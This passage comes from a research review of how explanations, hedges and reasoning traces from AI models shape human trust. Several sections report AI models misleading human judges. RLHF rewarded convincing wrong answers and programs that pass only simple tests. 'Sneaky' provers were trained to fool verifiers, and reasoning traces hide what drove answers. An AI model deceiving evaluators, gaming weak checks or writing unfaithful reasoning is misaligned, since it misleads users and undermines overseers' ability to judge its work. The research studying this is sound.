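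By contrast, *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, found that fewer people followed an AI with explanations than without them. The experiment asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some of them plausible explanations that did not reflect how the AI worked. People have strong opinions about songs, which may make them harder to persuade about a song than about which recipe to choose.

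Explanations might also make readers overestimate their understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they know how everyday devices such as zippers work, but rate their understanding lower after trying to explain the devices step by step. A clear paragraph from a chatbot could create a similar illusion, since following an argument takes less knowledge than producing one. Steyvers and colleagues did not test this, but they could have done so by asking readers to reconstruct the explanation from memory and then rate the answer again.

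### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The explanations a model gives by default seldom convey the uncertainty in its probabilities. This may be partly because training rewards text that people like. Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that once a model has written its answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it, much as people convince themselves that a choice was right after making it.

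Readers rely less on an answer when it expresses doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different introductory phrases. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% for "I would answer it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Similar phrases could have quite different effects, with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". These figures are all multiples of four, so there were probably about 25 responses per phrase, and some of the variation may be chance.

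Steyvers and colleagues proposed choosing the wording according to the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, an answer would begin with "I am not sure" if the model's probability was 0.65 or less, "I am somewhat sure" up to 0.75, and "I am sure" above that. They did not test such a system with participants. Instead, they reanalyzed the second experiment, where the wording was unrelated to the model's confidence, and kept only the ratings for which the two happened to match.

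In those ratings, the readers' AUC was 0.69 for GPT-3.5, 0.65 for PaLM 2 and 0.69 for GPT-4o mini, up from about 0.6 with default explanations. Calibration error fell for all three models. These results somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.65, which is still an improvement.

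Asking a model to sound doubtful can also change the content of its explanation. One exam question was about two carts that collide and stick together, so they must move at the same velocity. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a short explanation of why it was not sure, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities and ended by recommending a different, wrong answer. In another experiment, with 81 people, the researchers instead asked each model to rewrite its default explanation with more or less certainty. The AUC was again between 0.68 and 0.69, so the benefit does not seem to depend on invented doubts.

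People were more likely to recognize when the model might be wrong, but their own accuracy on the exam questions stayed the same because they still didn't know the right answers. Outside the experiment, someone warned this way could look the answer up.

### Hedges that send people to look things up

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up answers in any source they liked. Most also saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had written in 2023, half of which were wrong. For some of these people, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For others, half began with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

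| | No hedges | First-person hedges | General hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with correct AI answers | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Agreed with wrong AI answers | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 35.3% |
| Right overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |

The last column shows how often people reached the same answer as the AI without seeing the AI's answer. All the figures are estimates from statistical models, and the split between correct and wrong answers was exploratory.

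First-person hedges reduced over-reliance without making people reject more correct answers. People got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, with d′ rising from about 0.76 to 1.24. This is surprising because Kim and colleagues had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. The hedges did make people more careful. In the first-person group, people searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were more careful even when an answer had no hedge, agreeing with 56% of the wrong ones, compared with 67% in the group that never saw hedges.

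People who had no AI did best, partly because 93% of them searched the internet, compared with 19% of those who saw unhedged answers. The AI was also unusually unreliable. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate system, people with unhedged answers would do better than people without AI once the system was right more than about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, the system would need to be right more than about 58% of the time.

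Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording is more effective than general wording. Their evidence is thin because, although only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges, the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy. Participants did interpret the two wordings differently. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the doubt to limits of the AI, compared with 7.4% in the general group. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which gives companies a reason to avoid them.

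Other ways of showing doubt can reduce checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting its errors. Marking uncertainty on the relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead.

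Confidence labels may have little effect when they accompany a complete answer. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers at 3.77 on average when a label or phrase indicated high confidence and 3.62 when it indicated low confidence. That difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation.

### How well newer models judge their own answers

Matching the wording to a model's confidence helps only if that confidence predicts accuracy well. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions. Two models did better than a human tester on a score that penalizes confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. But the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The models wrote out these confidence figures, which may differ from the internal probabilities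 that Steyvers and colleagues used.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. A chatbot that based its wording on the model's confidence estimates would therefore hedge too much on the easiest questions and too little on the hard ones, where it is most likely to be wrong.

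## Explanations that argue for false claims

Most of the wrong explanations in the earlier experiments were ordinary mistakes. A language model can also argue for a false claim because someone asked it to, or because its training rewarded answers that people found convincing. In each case, the reader sees a wrong verdict with reasons for it.

### Right and wrong feedback on headlines

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested deliberate arguments for false claims on 1,192 people in the United States. About half rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then change the rating. The feedback was wrong about half the time. Some people saw only a verdict, while others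 also saw reasons written by GPT-3.

The researchers called the wrong feedback deceptive, but they chose the verdicts that GPT-3 explained. They gave it a headline followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" and had it continue. One true headline reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. The explanation for the wrong verdict stated that Biden had never visited troops there, only troops in Germany who might later go to Poland.

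The table shows the average ratings after the feedback, worked out from the published regression estimates.

| | Right verdict | Right verdict with reasons | Wrong verdict | Wrong verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False headlines | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True trivia | 3.81 | 3.90 | 2.43 | 2.25 |
| False trivia | 2.29 | 2.27 | 3.48 | 3.47 |

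The wrong verdict misled people more than the reasons given for it. People who saw only a wrong verdict rated true headlines about one point lower than people who saw only a right one, and adding reasons for the wrong verdict lowered ratings by another quarter of a point. People who saw those reasons found false headlines more believable than true ones.

People rated the headlines, so the nearest equivalent to an acceptance rate is the gap between their ratings of true and false ones. Adding reasons to the AI's verdict widened this gap by 0.22 points when the verdict was right and narrowed it by 0.50 points when it was wrong. If those effects held for other systems, adding reasons would help people tell true headlines from false ones only when the AI was right more than about 69% of the time.

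On trivia, adding reasons to a wrong verdict had no measurable effect beyond that of the verdict alone. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care less about trivia and so don't need reasons to change their minds. The verdict alone had also changed people's beliefs more on trivia than on headlines, which left less room for reasons to change them further.

### Were the false arguments more persuasive?

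The paper's title describes AI systems that give deceptive explanations as more convincing than honest ones, based on how far people changed their ratings of headlines. People changed their ratings of true headlines by an average of 0.94 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.54 after an honest one. For false headlines, the averages were 0.68 and 0.39.

But people had usually started out closer to the truth, so an honest explanation had less room to move them. Judging from the figures, people first rated false headlines at about 2. An honest explanation could lower that by at most one point, while a deceptive one could raise it by up to three. Honest explanations moved ratings about 40% of the possible distance, and deceptive ones about 23%. For true headlines, deceptive explanations moved ratings further, about 41% of the possible distance compared with 31% for honest ones. So it is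 unclear whether the deceptive explanations were more persuasive in themselves.

The explanations were also better than GPT-3's usual output. GPT-3 wrote five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines. The researchers ranked these by relevance and lack of repetition, checked the best ones by hand, and kept 28 headlines. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ measurably in length, tone or reading level, so readers could not use those features to spot the deceptive ones.

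Unfiltered text from GPT-3 would probably have persuaded fewer people. Current models write far better and need less filtering, so the effects could well be larger if the experiment were repeated today.

### Logic and reflection

The researchers also judged whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would follow if the explanation were true. For example, GPT-3 labeled as false a trivia statement that the Great Wall of China is longer than the distance between London and Beijing. Its explanation was that the wall is about 4,000 kilometers long and the cities are 4,334 kilometers apart, which is valid reasoning even though both figures are far too low. GPT-3's explanation supporting a false headline about Anthony Fauci winning the Nobel Peace Prize was invalid because it cited honors for HIV research, which someone can receive without winning the prize.

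*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), the published version, also reports the results for the 589 people who rated headlines. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid (an estimated rating of 2.35) than when it was valid (2.58). On true headlines, validity made no measurable difference. Danry and colleagues conclude that teaching people to spot bad logic could protect them.

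That conclusion needs better evidence. Only 11 of the headlines were false, and each had just one deceptive explanation, which was valid for four and invalid for seven. The seven included some of the wildest claims, such as that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantanamo Bay, so people may have doubted the headline without noticing a flaw in the argument. The analysis was also supposed to cover only people who saw explanations, but the table in the 2024 version lists 11,780 ratings, the total for everyone who rated headlines. If the analysis included people who saw only verdicts, part of the difference cannot come from the explanations.

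Even perfect logic would not help with the Great Wall argument, because the error is in the facts.

Reflective thinking did not reliably protect people either. Participants answered three questions from a cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people resist an answer that comes to mind quickly but is wrong. People who scored one standard deviation above average rated false headlines with deceptive explanations only about 0.05 points lower than people with average scores did. Three questions give only a rough measure, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

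Deceptive explanations misled even people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline. Danry and colleagues suggest that these people may have been more susceptible than others, perhaps from overconfidence. The estimates support a weaker conclusion, that self-rated knowledge mostly stopped helping when the explanations were deceptive. With the other kinds of feedback, people who rated their knowledge one standard deviation higher rated false headlines 0.11 to 0.18 points lower. With deceptive explanations, the difference shrank to 0.05 points.

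### Fact-checks that were wrong by accident

A model used to check claims can also mislead people. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 people in the United States 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group decided whether they believed each headline, and the other whether they would share it on social media. Within each group, some people saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could click to see ChatGPT's, and some saw fact-checks written by people.

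ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. It did much worse on the true headlines, often replying that an event was possible but that it had no information about it. The table compares people who always saw ChatGPT's fact-checks with people who saw none.

| Headline | ChatGPT's judgment | Number of headlines | Change in the share of people who believed it |
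|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | No significant change reported |
| True | Unsure | 13 | No significant change reported |
| True | False | 4 | Down 12.75 points |
| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.12 points |
| False | False | 18 | No significant change reported |

The only significant changes in belief made people less accurate. They became less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false, and more likely to believe false headlines for which it had given an uncertain answer. Willingness to share rose by 11.09 points for true headlines that ChatGPT had confirmed, but also by 9.77 points for false headlines with uncertain answers.

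People believed false headlines more after ChatGPT had expressed doubt about them, perhaps because they read "it is possible that" as mild support. They may also have noticed that ChatGPT readily called false headlines false, and inferred that a headline it was unsure about was probably true. That would have been a sensible inference, since 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. But people who reasoned this way should also have become more likely to believe those 13, and DeVerna and colleagues report no significant rise. Only two of the 15 were false, so the result may depend on something peculiar to those two.

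Across all 40 headlines, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not measurably change how well people told true headlines from false ones. DeVerna and colleagues scored this as the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Human-written fact-checks raised the score by about 18 percentage points, mainly by increasing belief in the true headlines.

This does not show that people find human arguments more convincing. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it had little chance to raise belief in the other true ones. Participants knew when ChatGPT had written a fact-check, but those who saw human fact-checks were not told who wrote them. Nobody saw ChatGPT's verdict without its text, so either could have caused the harm.

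When people could choose whether to see a fact-check, those who looked were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. They may have opened fact-checks for headlines they were already inclined to believe, so this result doesn't show that correct fact-checks make people more likely to believe false headlines.

### How training can reward convincing mistakes

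Training can also make wrong explanations more convincing, even if nobody intends it. Many chatbots are trained partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. If people tend to approve of wrong answers that look right, the second model learns to score them highly, and training can make them more common.

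Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small open models. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote computer programs. For each task, people judged the model's outputs from before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which was which. The 35 people judging answers had three minutes for each, and the ten students judging programs had ten minutes for each.

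For the questions, the researchers tried two kinds of reward. One came from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model when a program passed its two simplest tests. They chose this reward because a pilot study had found that students mostly relied on simple tests.

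| | Questions, rewarded for convincing arguments | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs people approved | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points | Up 14.3 points |
| People's judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. People approved more outputs but got worse at judging them, and with the first reward their judgments were wrong more than half the time.

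Wen and colleagues do not state how often people approved correct outputs, but the other figures give a rough idea. Suppose that the share of correct outputs stayed exactly the same. An extra approval of a wrong output raises both the approval rate and the error rate, while an extra approval of a correct output raises approval and lowers errors. So, as shares of all outputs,

change in approved wrong outputs = (change in approval + change in errors) ÷ 2

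change in approved correct outputs = (change in approval − change in errors) ÷ 2

For every 100 programs, people approved about 14 more wrong ones and hardly any more correct ones. With the Chatbot Arena reward, they approved about eight more wrong answers and one more correct answer. With the other reward, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and five fewer correct ones.

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. On a question about redirecting money to open-access journals, the trained model supported the wrong answer with made-up statistics presented as quotations, and one person took them as proof that the answer was correct. The original model sometimes revealed its mistake by defending one answer at first and the other by the end, which the trained model did less often.

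The wrong programs also became harder to check. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The trained model's code was also harder to follow, so the student had little besides their own tests to judge it by.

People used the full three minutes on answers from both models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on whether its outputs were actually correct, it became more accurate and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading outputs, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

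The time limits probably made the problem worse. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which most people cannot read properly in three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument. The models were also small by today's standards, with seven billion parameters each. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a newer open model, though they used AI raters.

A method that detects deliberate sabotage may miss this kind of problem. Earlier researchers trained a model to write flawed programs whenever a secret trigger appeared, then detected those programs almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. When Wen and colleagues adapted the method for their own programming model, it did little better than guessing.

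Research on explanations can also encourage misleading explanations. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, warn that the field uses the social sciences to decide what kinds of explanation to give, regardless of how informative they are. They call this a "perfect melting pot for the generation of deceptive explanations."

### Training models to be easier to check

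Rewarding a model only for correct answers does not guarantee good explanations. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on grade-school math problems. It wrote longer solutions, often solving the same problem in several ways, and they eventually became almost unreadable, though the final answers were still right. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging those from less heavily trained models.

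Kirchner and colleagues therefore tried to train for correctness and ease of checking together. They used a large model, the prover, to write solutions and a much smaller one, the verifier, to judge them. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth as much computing power in its initial training. The training went in rounds:

1. The verifier studied solutions to problems with known answers and learned to give correct solutions higher scores than wrong ones.
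2. The prover wrote new solutions, with instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". In the helpful role, its reward was for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly. In the sneaky role, its reward was for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.
3. A new verifier trained on a mixture that included the sneaky solutions, so that old tricks would stop working.

The reward depended on how a solution's score compared with the average for other attempts at the same problem. Let s be the amount by which it beat the average. Then

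reward = s, if s is above zero and the solution fits the role

reward = −s, if s is above zero and the solution does not fit the role

reward = −1, if s is zero or less

Even in the helpful role, the prover therefore received a penalty for a correct solution that the verifier, a weaker model, rated unconvincing.

The aim was completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects any wrong solution that a prover of the same kind can produce. Real models can meet these conditions only approximately, and no set of tests can show that a verifier would reject every possible misleading solution.

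The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9, but then gave 5 times 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The later solution's arithmetic is all correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

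### Human results and the cost in accuracy

The researchers hired 75 contractors to test whether solutions written for a small model were also easier for people to judge. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and made nearly 16,000 judgments on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. As the rounds went on, they judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they did about as well as they had with solutions from before the training, while the prover had become much better at math.

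Kirchner and colleagues report people's overall accuracy but not their separate acceptance rates for correct and incorrect solutions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from rejecting more incorrect solutions and how much from accepting more correct ones.

The evidence that the sneaky solutions fooled people is weaker. In a pilot study, people's accuracy in judging them fell over the rounds, which suggests that tricks that worked on the small model also worked on people. But only ten people took part, and they judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

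Training the helpful prover to write solutions that are easier to check improved its accuracy only about half as much as training for correct answers alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. The loss may be worthwhile, but only for someone who will check the solutions.

The method also depended on the size of the verifier. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions got worse. When it had as much computing power as the prover, it did not become harder to fool, and the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers had not fully tuned either setup, so better tuning might change these results.

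A larger limitation is that training needs problems with known answers, which are easy to find in school arithmetic but harder to find for disputed news stories. Math solutions also contain most of what a reader needs to check them. A small verifier could learn to check whether an argument about a headline is consistent, but without sources it could not check a made-up quotation any better than the reader could.

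Training a model to write solutions that are easy to check can make it less accurate. One way to reduce this loss of accuracy is to train separate models to solve the problem and explain the solution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, first train a solver only to be correct, then train a second model, called a translator, to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easier to check.

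The case is harder when the solver's answer is wrong, because a translator that keeps the answer has to argue for a false conclusion. A good translator would leave the mistake easy to find, but one trained only to make solutions look acceptable could hide it.

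## Judging exam answers from a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out their work, called a reasoning trace, before they give a final answer. Most of the explanations in the earlier experiments were written after the answer, to defend it. In an example from *ReTrace* (2025), a paper on ways to display traces, the model DeepSeek-R1 works out how much more money Betty needs for a $100 wallet. It gets $5 in a few lines, then rereads the question, repeats the sum and solves the problem again with algebra. In the paper's trace for another school problem, 65% of the steps were checks or refinements.

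Some companies let users read a model's whole reasoning trace. Others, including OpenAI with ChatGPT, often show a summary or hide some steps, as Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) note in *When the Chain Breaks*.

### Five ways to present the same answers

In May 2026, three researchers reported an experiment on whether reasoning traces help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They used DeepSeek-R1's answers to physics, chemistry and math problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering schools. They looked for participants who lacked the expertise to solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and four of the eight problems were the same for everyone. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

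The study had five groups of 24 or 25 people. One saw only the answer, one also saw the full trace, and one saw a summary of the trace in under 250 words. A fourth group saw a one-sided explanation of why the answer was correct, written by a model given only the question and the answer. The last group saw a contrastive explanation, the two-sided format that Si and colleagues had tried on Wikipedia claims.

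One problem is to find the value of an integral, and the AI's answer is correct. The trace contains a shortcut based on symmetry, a proof that the shortcut is valid and the worked integration. The summary keeps the shortcut but replaces the integration with the words "After performing the necessary calculations". The argument against the answer lists possible slips, such as a wrong sign, but no actual ones.

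| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right judgments | False trust | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% | 41.9% | 0.57 |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Contrastive explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 0.54 |

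The d′ values follow from the two acceptance rates. "False trust" is the researchers' term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. With p for the AI's accuracy, and a and b for the acceptance rates of correct and wrong answers, as before,

false trust = (1 − p) × b ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

False trust and over-reliance can move in opposite directions, though they are easy to confuse. People who saw one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers than people who saw only the answer, but their false trust was lower because they also accepted many more correct answers. False trust also depends heavily on how often the AI is right. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did here, false trust with the trace would drop from 41.9% to 7.4%.

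### Did the traces only persuade?

The researchers conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. They add that only the contrastive explanation made people better at telling which answers were right.

Their figures for the trace don't fit that description. People who saw the trace accepted 14.6 percentage points more of the correct answers than people who saw only the answer, and about the same share of the wrong ones. Persuasion alone should have raised both. The trace group also judged as accurately as the contrastive group, with a slightly higher d′. The one-sided explanation fits somewhat better, since acceptance of wrong answers rose by 3.8 points, though acceptance of correct answers rose much more, by 13.6.

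The summary group also accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones, though by smaller margins than the group given contrastive explanations.

People accepted wrong answers least often with the contrastive explanation. They rejected 53% of wrong answers with it and 46% with the trace, so someone who mainly wants to catch errors might prefer the contrastive explanation. If these rates held, the trace would give higher overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about half the time.

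The groups were small, so these results are uncertain. If every judgment is treated as independent, the 14.6-point rise in acceptance of correct answers could plausibly be from 2 to 28 points. The gap between acceptance of correct and wrong answers was about 15 points wider with the trace than with the answer alone, but it could plausibly be from 4 points narrower to 34 points wider. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that traces help people tell correct answers from wrong ones, but it gives no good reason to say that they don't.

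The researchers' significance tests compare each format with the contrastive explanation. They do not compare the trace with the answer alone, although the researchers' claim about traces depends on that comparison. The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the contrastive one (p = 0.017). The trace did not differ significantly from the contrastive explanation in acceptance of wrong answers (p = 0.14), acceptance of correct answers (p = 0.07) or accuracy (p = 0.93).

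People were 7.3 points more accurate with the contrastive explanation than with the answer alone, a difference that was significant by one statistical test (p = 0.032). Another calculation in the same paper gives a range of −2.6 to 17.0 points for the difference, so there may have been no benefit. Half of the judgments concerned the same four problems, and a different four might have changed the ranking.

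### Traces that people found unhelpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes 83.0% of the time for the one-sided explanation, 72.4% for the contrastive one, 64.0% for the summary and 56.5% for the trace. The one-sided explanation scored highest even though the model that wrote it had never seen the reasoning behind the answer.

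The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the number of answers people accepted in each case.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, rated helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Trace, rated unhelpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Contrastive, rated helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
| Contrastive, rated unhelpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

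When people found a trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer. Most of the traces' value for checking came from the ones people found unhelpful. With those, people rejected more than three-quarters of the wrong answers, but also almost half of the correct ones. Perhaps a trace that wandered or made no sense to them served as a warning. With the contrastive explanation, people could tell right answers from wrong ones only when they found the text helpful.

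However, people rated the reasoning after judging the answers, so someone who had decided that an answer was wrong may have called the reasoning unhelpful for that reason.

### People who knew how to solve the problem

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. The table shows the share of correct judgments, with false trust in brackets.

| | Knew the answer immediately | Might solve it with more time | Could not solve it |
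|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Full trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary of trace | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Contrastive explanation | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation. They could compare the AI's answer with their own, and extra text may only have given them reasons to doubt themselves. But this result rests on few judgments. In the answer-only group, the averages imply about 35 out of 192.

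The contrastive explanation did best among people who thought they might solve the problem with more time. They may have known enough to weigh two arguments but not enough to solve the problem alone. Among people who could not solve the problem, the full trace had a small lead on both measures. The researchers recommend contrastive explanations for lay users, but these figures support using the full trace at least as strongly.

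### Why a trace may not show how the model decided

A trace that looks like a record of the model's thinking can leave out what determined the answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their written reasoning justified the choice on other grounds. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites this work among the evidence that written reasoning is often a justification after the fact.

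Researchers can also alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same however the steps are altered, it probably depended little on them.

Models trained to reason do better on some of these tests. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) put cues in exam questions. When a cue influenced the answer, DeepSeek-R1 described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. A reader of R1's traces would still have had no sign of the cue in about two cases out of five.

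Whether a model mentions a cue may depend on the kind of cue. *Lie to Me* reviews a test with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the harmful hints are the ones that lead to errors, this bias helps someone checking the answer, but it gives them little reason to trust the trace as a full account.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without artificially planted cues. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning for each.

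More recently, in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes, simple programs that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as a language model that had read the entire reasoning trace. This suggests that the hint had often influenced the model's internal state before the trace began.

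As with other explanations, a reader who can check a trace's steps can still find it helpful when it is unfaithful, and a faithful trace can still be wrong, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out. But most participants judging exam problems could not check the steps, so they had to go by how the reasoning looked.

### What readers notice

People are poor at guessing how the parts of a trace affect one another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from traces by DeepSeek-R1 and another open model, Qwen-3, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the removed one. They then showed 80 people a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four it depended on. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random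 guessing. Even on questions where at least half of them agreed, the most popular choice was right only about 40% of the time.

Some dependencies were strange. In one trace about a runner, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A sensible reader would instead pick the sentence that stated the distance. The test therefore shows that readers misjudge which sentences the text depends on, but not that they would miss an error in it. All the models' answers in this experiment were correct.

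Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, tested whether people notice deliberately false explanations. They asked 99 people to imagine being reporters who had AI help with headlines. The model had been instructed to invent explanations for some of its suggestions. People trusted these suggestions as much as the others when they rated each response separately, but ranked them lower when they compared responses side by side.

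A chatbot usually gives one response at a time, so its users are in the same position as the participants who noticed nothing. But the experiment measured only the trust people reported, on a task with no right answer. The researchers also had to assume that the ordinary explanations were faithful, which the tests on hints give reason to doubt.

Some kinds of errors within the reasoning are easier to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about whether the behavior in a picture and text was morally acceptable. The reasoning was either sound or contained one planted error.

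| | People who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Most people missed the omissions and agreed with the verdict almost as much as when the reasoning was sound. Park and colleagues found that omissions were also the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six models. Summaries leave out steps by design, so a reader cannot tell whether a missing step was also missing from the model's reasoning.

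A confident tone lowered the odds that people reported an error by about 39% compared with a neutral one, but didn't change how much they agreed with or trusted the AI. The rates in the table may overstate how often ordinary readers would notice errors, because the researchers asked people directly whether the reasoning contained one.

### Displays that make errors easier to find

A better layout might help readers who get lost in long reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared plain text with three interactive displays of solutions to school math problems. One showed the steps one at a time, another laid them out like computer code, and the third drew them as a diagram with arrows from each quantity to the next. All three kept the problem on screen beside a short summary and gave each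 quantity its own color.

Each of 125 students judged ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, and named the faulty step when they thought a solution was wrong.

| | Plain text | Step by step | Code | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgments | 73.5% | 80.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step found | 66.1% | 79.3% | 80.1% | 85.2% |
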